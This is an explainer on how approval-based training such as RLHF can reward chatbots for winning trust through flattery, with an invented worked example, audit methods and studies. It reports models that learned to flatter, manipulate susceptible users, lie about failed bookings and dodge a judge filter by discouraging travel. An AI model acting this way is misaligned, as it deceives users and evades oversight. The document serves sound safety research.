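# Training objectives that avoid steering user trust and reliance

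## How training on approval can reward a chatbot for being trusted

A chatbot is a language model, a program that produces text, trained to hold conversations. The developer first trains it to predict a large body of existing text, then to imitate examples of good answers. Next, the model writes its own answers, each answer is scored, and training makes the kinds of answer that score highly more likely. Many of these scores come from people, either directly or through a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. They measure approval, meaning how good the answer seemed to the rater. When people give better ratings to an adviser they trust, a chatbot can raise its score by becoming more trusted, even without becoming more reliable.

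Engineers call the score the *reward*. The model's *policy* is its rule for answering: for a given prompt (everything in the conversation so far), the probability of each possible reply. Scoring every reply by hand would be slow and costly, so developers usually collect a limited set of comparisons, in which a person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, and fit a *preference model* to them. The preference model gives each reply a number r, and the gap between two numbers predicts how often people prefer one reply to the other. In the widely used Bradley–Terry formula,

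P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))),

equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of 1 means that people pick the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time. The developer then uses r as the reward. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the usual training objective as

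expected reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy ‖ old policy),

where the KL term measures how far training has moved the policy from where it started, and β sets how hard training pushes towards reward. The policy that maximises this has a simple form:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β·r(y)).

Training multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that a trait therefore becomes more common exactly when it goes along with higher reward (strictly, when it covaries positively with e^(β·r) among the old policy's replies). Their concern is sycophancy, which means affirming a user's view against the facts or sound judgement. If raters reliably prefer an honest correction, the same training makes sycophancy rarer. But the factor depends only on the size of the reward, so a reply that scored well by making the user trusting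 counts the same as one that got the same score by being right.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI does not blame the new reward alone. It launched the update partly because the small group of users who tried it beforehand had seemed to like it.

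### Trust, reliance and rapport

*Trust* is the user's expectation that the assistant is competent and acts in the user's interest. *Reliance* is following the assistant's output instead of checking it or deciding alone. The two often occur together, but a person short of time may follow a system they only half believe. This is one of several reasons why *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour.

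Neither a high nor a low level of reliance is good in itself. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI systems and argue that measures of trust do not show whether people follow the advice in the right cases. The literature they cover mostly defines *appropriate reliance* as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. But many questions in a conversation have no single right answer, and checking takes time, so a slightly wider definition works better. Reliance is appropriate when the user follows the assistant in the cases where that serves them better than checking, and only in those cases.

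A developer shouldn't penalise all trust, because an assistant whose users believe nothing it tells them saves them no work, however good its answers are. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people easy access to web search and a chatbot that answered three of six factual questions correctly. Some participants checked every answer because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others never checked. An objective that lowered everyone's trust would help the people who never checked but hurt those who checked everything.

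The developer wants to discourage trust that comes from a particular source. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust as *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the system worse would lower the trust. Its example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because the interface looks polished. That user would trust the model just as much if it got worse but the interface stayed the same. In principle, researchers could test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the system worse and measuring it again. By this definition, even trust in a good system is unwarranted if the user would have trusted a bad one just as much.

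The same test separates *benign rapport* from *manipulative cultivation*, which look alike in a transcript. Benign rapport is warmth and familiarity that leave the user's trust dependent on how good the assistant actually is. Manipulative cultivation raises trust by means that would work as well for an unreliable assistant, such as praising the user's intelligence. The distinction is hard to maintain in training because raters may reward both in the same way. *Position* (2026) argues that where labels reward affirmation, models learn to confuse emotional support with endorsement of what the user believes.

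A friendly tone does not determine whether a reply steers users' trust, and the evidence on how tone affects users is mixed. In the experiment with 199 people, the warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one but added "Amazing question!" at the start, emotional words and some emojis. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when they came from the warm chatbot. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports a larger study by the same team, in which 407 people decided on a fictional flood-defence budget. Greetings, praise and emojis made no detectable difference to reliance in that study. Both studies varied the tone and kept the content fixed, so neither tested a warm reply that also includes information about when to believe it.

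### Incentives and side effects

A useful assistant changes its users. That change may be the main purpose of a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, so an objective that ruled out all influence would rule out the service. The important question in choosing an objective is whether it rewards the change. An objective creates an *influence incentive* when the policies that score best change the user's state because doing so raises the score. A *side effect* is a change in the user that the objective does not reward. To tell them apart, one can imagine holding the user's trust fixed and scoring the reply again. If the score drops, part of the reward came from trust.

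Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, explain why it may be better to remove such an incentive than to correct it. They call a part of the world *delicate* when it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate influence, such as a person's political beliefs. Trust fits this description well. The right amount depends on the question, the assistant and what the user already knows, which nobody can specify in advance for every conversation. Without the incentive, the assistant no longer gains by influencing the user's trust, but it may still do so by accident. For example, a model that states everything fluently and confidently can lead people to overestimate it even if its reward never depended on their doing so. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only where accidental influence is unlikely to do much harm. Farquhar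 and colleagues call this condition stability, and they do not know how to prove it.

### The three-reply case

A small example makes it possible to compare objectives by calculation. It is invented, and so is every number in it.

A user talks with an assistant over two turns. In turn 1, the user shares a plan for renovating a kitchen, and the assistant can give one of three replies. The *plain* reply only comments correctly on the plan. The *warm and informative* reply makes the same comments in a friendly way, and adds which questions the assistant answers reliably (such as how much tile is needed) and which the user should look up (such as local building rules). The *flattering* reply praises the plan and the user's judgement in words that an assistant could use without knowing anything about kitchens. On a scale from 0 to 1, users rate the plain reply 0.6, the warm and informative reply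 0.8, and the flattering reply 0.9.

In turn 2 the user asks further questions, and the assistant gives the same answers whichever reply it gave in turn 1. Half of these answers are sure and half are unsure. Following a sure answer is worth 0.9 to the user, and following an unsure one is worth −0.1, a slight harm on average. Checking either kind is worth 0.6, because the user gets a sound answer but spends time on it. Users rate the answer before they learn how things turned out, giving it 1.0 if they followed it and 0.6 if they checked it.

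The first reply affects only what users do next. After the plain reply, they follow half of the sure answers and half of the unsure ones, because they can't tell which is which. After the warm reply, they follow 90% of the sure answers and 10% of the unsure ones. After flattery, they follow 90% of both.

The turn-2 rating depends only on the overall share of answers that users follow, which is 50%, 50% and 90%:

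- plain: 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80
- warm: 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80
- flattering: 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96

The real value to the user depends on which answers they follow. Averaging over the sure half and the unsure half gives:

- plain: ½ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) + ½ (0.5 × −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.50
- warm: ½ (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) + ½ (0.1 × −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.435 + 0.265 = 0.70
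- flattering: ½ (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) + ½ (0.9 × −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.435 − 0.015 = 0.42

| First reply | Turn-1 rating | Turn-2 rating | Total rating | Overall reliance | Real turn-2 value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Warm and informative | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 50% | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.9 | 0.96 | 1.86 | 90% | 0.42 |

Flattery earns the highest total rating, though it is the worst of the three replies for the user. A user who ignored the assistant's advice and checked everything would get 0.60, so the flattered user would have done better never to follow the advice. Training doesn't have to optimize the total rating very strongly to produce mostly flattery. If the three replies start out equally likely and the total rating is the reward for the first reply, the formula for the new policy gives flattery a probability of 73% at β = 5 and over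 99% at β = 20.

Flattery scores 0.26 higher than the warm reply. Of this lead, 0.10 comes from turn 1, because users enjoyed flattery more, and 0.16 comes from turn 2, because they then followed more answers. The turn 2 part is the influence incentive, and it is large enough to put flattery ahead by itself. Even if users liked flattery less than the warm reply and rated it only 0.7 in turn 1, its total would be 1.66, compared with 1.60 for the warm reply.

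The plain and warm replies show why it is not enough to measure how often users follow the chatbot. Users follow half the answers after each, yet the warm reply is worth 0.20 more. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, split the loss from imperfect reliance into two parts, one from following the AI too often or too seldom and the other from following it in the wrong cases. A user who followed every sure answer and no unsure one would get 0.75, at a reliance of 50%. The plain reply falls short of that by 0.25 and the warm reply by 0.05, in both cases entirely because users follow the AI in the wrong cases. After flattery the user falls short by 0.33, and 0.28 of this comes from following too often, because even a user who chose perfectly which answers to follow could get no more than 0.47 if they had to follow 90% of them.

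Penalizing reliance also works badly here. Suppose the developer subtracts some amount from the rating for every answer the user follows. The warm reply scores higher than flattery only if the penalty exceeds 0.65. But a followed answer earns only 0.4 more than a checked one, so any penalty above 0.4 rewards the assistant for getting users to check everything, even the sure answers. A penalty large enough to make flattery score lower would therefore also reward the assistant for talking users out of good advice.

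No study of real users supplies the 90% figures, but the first-turn ratings have some support. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in all. In one, participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either did or did not side with them. Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also came away more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. These results fit the pattern of the flattering reply, though the experiment recorded people's intentions and not what they later did. On whether training finds such replies, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that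 models trained on simulated ratings identified and manipulated the vulnerable users even when these were 2% of the total.

With these numbers, any remedy must stop the flattering reply from scoring highest and make the warm, informative reply score highest instead. An objective that did only the first might give the highest score to the plain reply, which avoids flattery but leaves the user 0.20 worse off.

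## Finding out whether a training signal pays for trust

A developer can test a reward before training on it, and the method that takes the least compute is *best-of-N* sampling. For each prompt, the current model writes N replies, the reward scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger N selects more strongly for high reward, roughly as stronger training would, but leaves the model unchanged. The developer then measures what share of the kept replies show the behaviour of concern, such as praise that an unreliable assistant could give just as easily. If that share grows with N, the reward favours the behaviour, and training on that reward would probably make the behaviour more common.

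In the three-reply case, suppose the replies start out equally likely and the reward is the total rating. Best-of-N then picks a flattering reply whenever at least one of the N replies is flattering, which has probability 1 − (2/3)^N. The share of flattery rises from 33% at N = 1 to 56% at N = 2, 80% at N = 4 and 96% at N = 8. A rarer behaviour needs a larger N to become common. If the model flattered in only 5% of its replies, the share would be 34% at N = 8 and 81% at N = 32.

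Shapira and colleagues derive a general formula for this change. If no two replies tie,

change in the share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where g is 1 for replies that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest, and U is the fraction of the model's replies that score no higher than the reply in question. At N = 32, a reply that beats 90% of the others has a U^(N−1) of about 0.04, compared with 1 for the best possible reply. Selection this strong depends almost entirely on the few percent of replies that score highest.

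The formula uses only the order of the scores. Flattery would produce the same curve if it scored 0.01 above the warm reply instead of 0.26, but the smaller lead would matter much less in training. A developer should also compare the average reward of replies with and without the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues prove that under weak training the sign of this gap determines whether the behaviour becomes more common. Under strong training a few replies with extremely high scores can outweigh the average, so a developer needs both checks. In Shapira and colleagues' computational experiments, gaps in average reward were common and predicted the direction in which a model's behaviour changed.

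### Separating trust from enjoyment

A rising curve does not show why the reward favours flattery, since users may simply enjoy it. To test whether the reward also favours replies that increase trust, the developer can rescore the same replies with the user's later reliance held fixed, for example by scripting a simulated user's second turn.

With the original numbers, fixing reliance at 50% removes the influence incentive and lowers flattery's total from 1.86 to 1.70. That still beats the warm reply's 1.60, so the best-of-N curve doesn't change, and the only difference is flattery's smaller lead. The curves separate if users rate flattery lower in the first turn, at 0.7. Flattery then totals 1.66 when it can raise reliance and 1.50 when it can't. At N = 8, selection keeps it 96% of the time in the first condition and 4% in the second.

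The developer should also repeat the test for different types of user, because an average can hide a harmful result. Suppose the original numbers hold for only 2% of users. The other 98% rate flattery 0.5, and hearing it doesn't increase their reliance on the assistant, so flattery's total for them is 1.30, the lowest of the three. At N = 8, selection almost never keeps flattery for this majority but keeps it 96% of the time for the 2%. Across all users, the share of flattery falls from 33% to about 2%, so a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the reward discourages flattery.

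### The test on Claude's preference model

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published audit of this kind. It studies *disempowerment*, which is broader than misplaced trust, in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. The paper defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on their values. They do not treat deference as harmful in itself, and give the example of patients who defer to their doctors.

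The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's. Severe potential for distorting beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives this as about 1 in 1,300, with 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development.

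The researchers also graded signs that a user might be easier to disempower, including emotional attachment, dependence, personal vulnerability and treating the assistant as an authority. Disempowerment potential generally rose with each sign. These signs are natural categories for splitting an audit by user type. Severe vulnerability alone appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three types of distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. When the transcript contained signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own, ratings fell below average, often because the users said they regretted it. When there were signs that users had adopted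 false beliefs, ratings stayed above average. This matters for hindsight feedback because a later rating can correct an earlier one only if the user has noticed the mistake by then.

Users chose whether to give these ratings, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. The data show that potentially disempowering conversations were popular with the users who rated them, which is a reason for developers to worry. But they can't isolate the effect of the assistant's behaviour, because people who ask for firm answers may also rate more generously.

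The best-of-N test avoids that problem by comparing alternative answers to the same prompt. Sharma and colleagues had a model write 3,600 conversations that ended with an opening for a disempowering reply, such as a user asking to be told what to do. They kept the 360 that most often drew such replies from a model told to validate users and give decisive guidance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and another Claude model judged whether each reply supported disempowerment. They selected replies with a standard preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For comparison, they used two artificial selectors, one that chose a disempowering reply whenever one was available and one that always avoided them.

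Selecting harder with the standard preference model did not much change the share of disempowering replies. Unlike the users' thumbs ratings, the model neither strongly favoured nor strongly penalised them. Training on it would probably not make the behaviour much more common, which is mildly good news, but it would not remove the behaviour either.

A preference model can have strong preferences on particular prompts even when the average is flat. In one example, a user with a report due, who hadn't eaten by the afternoon, asked the assistant to "just decide for me". The preference model gave 0.84 to a reply that told the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes, and −0.14 to one that gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user. The grader counted the first reply as disempowering, but making a decision about lunch for a tired person who asks for one may help them. A reward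 that favoured the second reply would discourage this kind of help along with the harmful kind.

The grader was also noisy. Sharma and colleagues found that it sometimes classified similar replies differently for no visible reason, and sometimes classified identical advice differently depending on whether the assistant had added a phrase like "you know best". They warn that the true effect may be smaller than the measured one. Purely random errors would instead make the measured effect smaller than the true one. If a grader mislabels 20% of replies at random, a true rise of 10 percentage points appears as a rise of 6.

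### How training found the susceptible users

Best-of-N can only select from replies the model already gives, but training changes the model, so later rounds can build on whatever scored well in earlier ones. Williams and colleagues studied this process in 2024 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training.

The study used four simulated environments, in which language models played the users and produced the ratings. In the therapy setting, users described a temptation such as drug use and gave high ratings to responses that encouraged it. In the booking setting, the assistant's booking tool failed, but users could not see the error. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it had a good experience that raised their later ratings. In the political setting, users preferred responses that agreed with their views.

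In each round, the assistant held thousands of these conversations. The researchers used the best-rated ones as examples to imitate and the worst-rated ones as examples to avoid. They trained the model on both sets using KTO, a method that can learn from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings without paired comparisons. They then repeated the process with the new model until the ratings stopped rising. Within a few rounds, the assistant encouraged users to take drugs, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded and agreed with extreme political views.

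The finding about the 2% of vulnerable users comes from a second experiment, in which only some of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It also targeted susceptible users when their descriptions did not mention that they were gullible. The model scored about the same on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests as it had before training, because the test prompts did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

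Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the damage. The first was to mix conventional safety data into each round. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the training set. The model scored better on safety tests but remained almost as harmful in the therapy setting. The safety data consisted of general examples, which did not remove the reward for encouraging a susceptible user.

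The second was to use another language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles, one with a five-point scale of harm and one that used rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the harm, but the assistant could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The judge was less likely to flag this, and the assistant still avoided the low rating that came with admitting an error.

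These experiments show what training can do with a given pattern of ratings, but not how many real people rate that way. The researchers call the advice setting unrealistic, but argue that this matters less given the 2% result, since a small minority is enough. The same pattern appeared in larger models from another family, Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are old and small by current standards. The researchers also tried training over longer conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was too unstable to increase the harm further.

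The results apply most directly to ratings from the assistant's own users. These users reveal a great deal about themselves during the conversations they rate, so a model can exploit weaknesses specific to each user. A model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) begins to fill the gap left by simulated users with a reward model that predicts how often real users will give a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates of a chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with users' actual reactions. The model predicts approval well, but the paper recommends combining it with separate checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety, because used alone it mostly captures positive tone. The paper also defends the signal by noting that it correlates with users staying longer. But users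 may stay because the assistant is good or because it has won their trust by other means, and this correlation doesn't show which.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with human participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative cues and how much participants' beliefs and behaviour change. An audit needs both measurements because counting flattery in the selected replies shows what the reward favours, but only an experiment with people can show whether that flattery makes them rely on the assistant more.

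### What sycophantic advice did to people

The best evidence on how people respond comes from Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026). Their paper adds a third experiment to the two in the preprint, for a total of 2,405 participants.

In the first two experiments, each participant imagined being in one of four disputes taken from an online forum. Forum members had judged the person in each story to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had sided with that person. Participants read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum. The first experiment also compared a warm, human-like style with a neutral one. In the second, some participants were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. In the third, the experiment on real quarrels described earlier, 800 people each chatted for eight turns with a supportive or a critical chatbot.

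The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7, except for trust, which ran from 0 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, style varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
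| Perceived quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, willingness to repair the relationship was about 10% lower after sycophantic advice. When participants in the imagined disputes wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read the sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. The effects on trust were smaller, at 6% to 9% in the first and third experiments. Nobody measured reliance over time, and the "dependence" in the study's title is based on what participants said about using the chatbot again. Longer studies, such as a month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI, can better show what happens after repeated use.

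Two of the results matter for the design of an audit. A warm style had no detectable effect on whether participants thought they had been right or wanted to make amends, so making the assistant sound colder would probably not have protected them. Participants trusted advice less when they believed it came from an AI, but its sycophancy influenced their judgement just as much, so a developer who measured only trust would have missed this influence.

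The study had no neutral condition, so it can't show whether flattery raised trust or criticism lowered it. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" replies as agreement. The live chat also can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. Its critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done, so some participants may have been right to trust it less. The imagined disputes are better evidence on this question because the forum's verdict provides an outside standard, and by that standard participants trusted the worse adviser more.

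### The signals behind the GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025. It changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company named the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher training data as possible causes. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

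None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Its trial with a small group of users relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that users like because it flatters them does well on all three, and the thumbs ratings were also part of the training reward. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but the company gave more weight to the positive numbers. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user data look good.

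OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help where users come to regret bad advice. But in the three-reply case, counting the second turn increases flattery's lead, because the additional trust raises the rating in that turn. Counting ratings over a longer period can therefore strengthen the influence incentive, unless users have learned by then whether the advice was any good.

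### What to do with the result

If flattery becomes more common under selection but loses its advantage when reliance is held constant, the training signal rewards trust and the developer should change the objective. Filters and additional safety data leave that incentive in place, and the booking assistant is an example of what can result. If flattery keeps the same advantage when reliance is held constant, the problem is that raters enjoy flattery. The developer should then examine the comparisons used to train the preference model and could, for instance, have raters check the facts before they choose.

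A correction to the reward can limit the damage in the meantime. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making sycophancy more common. In the three-reply case at β = 5, their method subtracts 0.34 from the flattering reply's total. Training then produces the warm reply 49% of the time and the plain reply 18%, but flattery stays at 33%, where it started. The penalty also needs a detector that can tell flattery from honest praise, and the model may learn forms of flattery that the detector misses.

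Before approving a reward on the basis of a flat curve, the developer should check that the sampled replies contain the behaviour at all and that the grader recognises it. The developer should also sample susceptible users separately. If they make up 2% of the population, a random set of 360 prompts will include only about seven from them, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

When the share of flattery falls, the developer still has to find out what replaces it. A reward that selects the plain reply would pass the test for flattery, but the developer could not tell from the second-turn ratings that the warm reply serves users better. To find out, the developer has to include questions with known answers and record whether people follow the assistant when it is right and check it when it is wrong.

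The audit should cover the full combination of rewards the developer plans to use, because OpenAI's changes had each passed on their own. The developer should also repeat the audit during training and have people read a fresh sample of the highest-scoring replies each time. A grader that checks only for false claims of a successful booking would pass an assistant that had learned to talk users out of the trip.

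## Choosing which version of the user the objective serves

When an audit shows that a reward favours replies that raise trust, the developer needs a different objective and has to decide whose ratings to use. A user may judge a conversation differently at the end than they would have at the start. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her fast food. The assistant can serve the earlier Alice or the later one. The choice is harder if the assistant had soothed her worries about her health in the meantime because that made her easier to satisfy.

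### A model of a user who can change

The usual model for training on rewards is the *Markov decision process*. At each step t, the world is in a state s and the system takes an action a. The world moves to a new state s′, with a probability that depends on s and a, and the system receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over H steps, where H is the *horizon*. The reward function R stays the same throughout.

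The *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* of Carroll and colleagues adds the user's cognitive state, θ. This covers anything in the user's mind that affects how they rate the assistant's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The model has two main parts:

- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that an action moves the world to s′ and the user to θ′.
- R(s, a, s′; θ) is the reward that a user in state θ would give to that step. For short, R(aₜ; θ) is the reward they would give to the step at time t.

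For a chatbot, s includes the conversation so far and the user's circumstances, and a is the next reply. The user doesn't have to be in state θ at time t for R(aₜ; θ) to make sense. For example, a sober person can say how they want a friend to treat them when they're drunk, and this may differ from what they will say they want once drunk.

Trust belongs in θ because it is a belief that changes ratings. In the three-reply case, flattery makes the user more trusting, so they rate the same answers higher. One could object that this user has changed their mind about the assistant, not about what they want. Carroll and colleagues have some sympathy with this objection and find it strange to call a change of belief a change of reward, but they include beliefs in θ because methods that learn rewards from people's feedback can't reliably separate beliefs, moods and preferences.

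To say that an assistant influenced someone, one needs to know how that person would have developed without it. The model therefore assumes an *inaction policy*, π_noop, under which the system does nothing. The *natural evolution* of the user is the probability distribution over paths θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on under this policy. A policy π influences the user if it produces a different distribution:

P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop).

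Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the user. This definition is broader than the one used so far because it also covers influence that is a side effect.

Inaction has no obvious meaning for a chatbot. It could be a bland answer, no answer, or a world without the chatbot, and each gives a different baseline. In the three-reply case, the plain reply can stand in for inaction if we assume it leaves the user's reliance where it would have been anyway.

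### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a recommender system chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, Bob enters an influenced state. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Bob's rating of each action depends on the state he is in:

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
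| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even when he has become a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob always wants to see it. No policy is best according to both, which makes the problem *normatively ambiguous* in the paper's terms.

Suppose the developer adds up the ratings that Bob gives at each moment. This is the *real-time reward*, the sum of R(aₜ; θₜ) over all steps. If Bob starts in his natural state, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step costs 100 once and earns 100 each time after that:

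−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200.

Over two steps, doing nothing earns a total reward of 20 and influencing Bob earns 0. Over three steps, influence earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30; over ten, the totals are 800 and 100. Changing Bob lowers the reward only once, while the benefit grows with every further step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a user who has two possible states and cannot return to the first. If the long-run average reward per step can be higher after the change than without it, then maximising real-time reward over a long enough horizon always causes the change.

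The case for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment should be the one to judge it. Recommender systems that add up clicks over time work roughly this way. So would a chatbot trained on the sum of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a user gives during a conversation.

The example may understate how strongly Bob would object to becoming a conspiracy theorist, but even if natural Bob rated the first act of influence at −1,000, influencing him would still give the higher total from the 13th step. To prevent this, he would have to make his rating more negative as the horizon grew, and influenced Bob could respond by raising his own ratings, and so on without end. Adding the ratings together also assumes that both versions of Bob use the same scale, which nothing in the data guarantees.

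A less dramatic example in the paper's appendix is closer to how trust works. The user at first rates inaction 5 and an attempt to influence them 0. After being influenced, they rate everything 20 points higher, so inaction gets 25 and influence 20. Both versions of the user prefer inaction. But over ten steps, inaction scores 50 in total, while influencing the user at every step except the last scores 185. Trust can have the same effect if a trusting user gives every answer a higher rating. The objective then rewards winning the user's trust, even if the user would prefer, both before and after, that the assistant not try.

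### Changing the evaluator

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. *Myopic reward* counts only the immediate rating of each action, so it shortens the horizon without changing the evaluator. The other seven differ in whose evaluation counts. The table shows which policy each one selects for Bob over a long horizon, for a would-be poet named Derek, and in the three-reply case.

| Objective | What it maximises | Bob, starting natural | Derek | Three replies |
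|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Sum of R(aₜ; θₜ) | Influence | Leave alone | Flattering |
| Final | Sum of R(aₜ; θ_H) | Influence | Push into poetry | Flattering |
| Initial | Sum of R(aₜ; θ₀) | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Flattering |
| Natural shifts | Sum of R(aₜ; θ), weighted by P(θₜ = θ) under inaction | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Flattering |
| Constrained real-time | Sum of R(aₜ; θₜ), with θ evolving as under inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone | Plain |
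| Privileged | Sum of R(aₜ; θ*) for a chosen θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Warm, if θ* is well informed |
| Unambiguously desirable | No sum; every version of the user must prefer the policy to inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone | Flattering |

*Final reward* uses the user's judgement at the end, on the grounds that people often see things more clearly in retrospect. But it ignores the user's earlier judgements, so it gives the system even more reason to influence Bob than real-time reward does. Influence scores higher even over a single step, because influenced Bob rates that step 100, while uninfluenced Bob would have rated inaction 10. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to this objective, since raters judge a reply after reading all of it, when any flattery or air of authority has already affected them. In the three-reply case, flattery keeps its lead of 0.26 unless the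 user has lowered their rating of the first reply by more than that by the end, and they have little reason to do so before seeing how the advice worked out.

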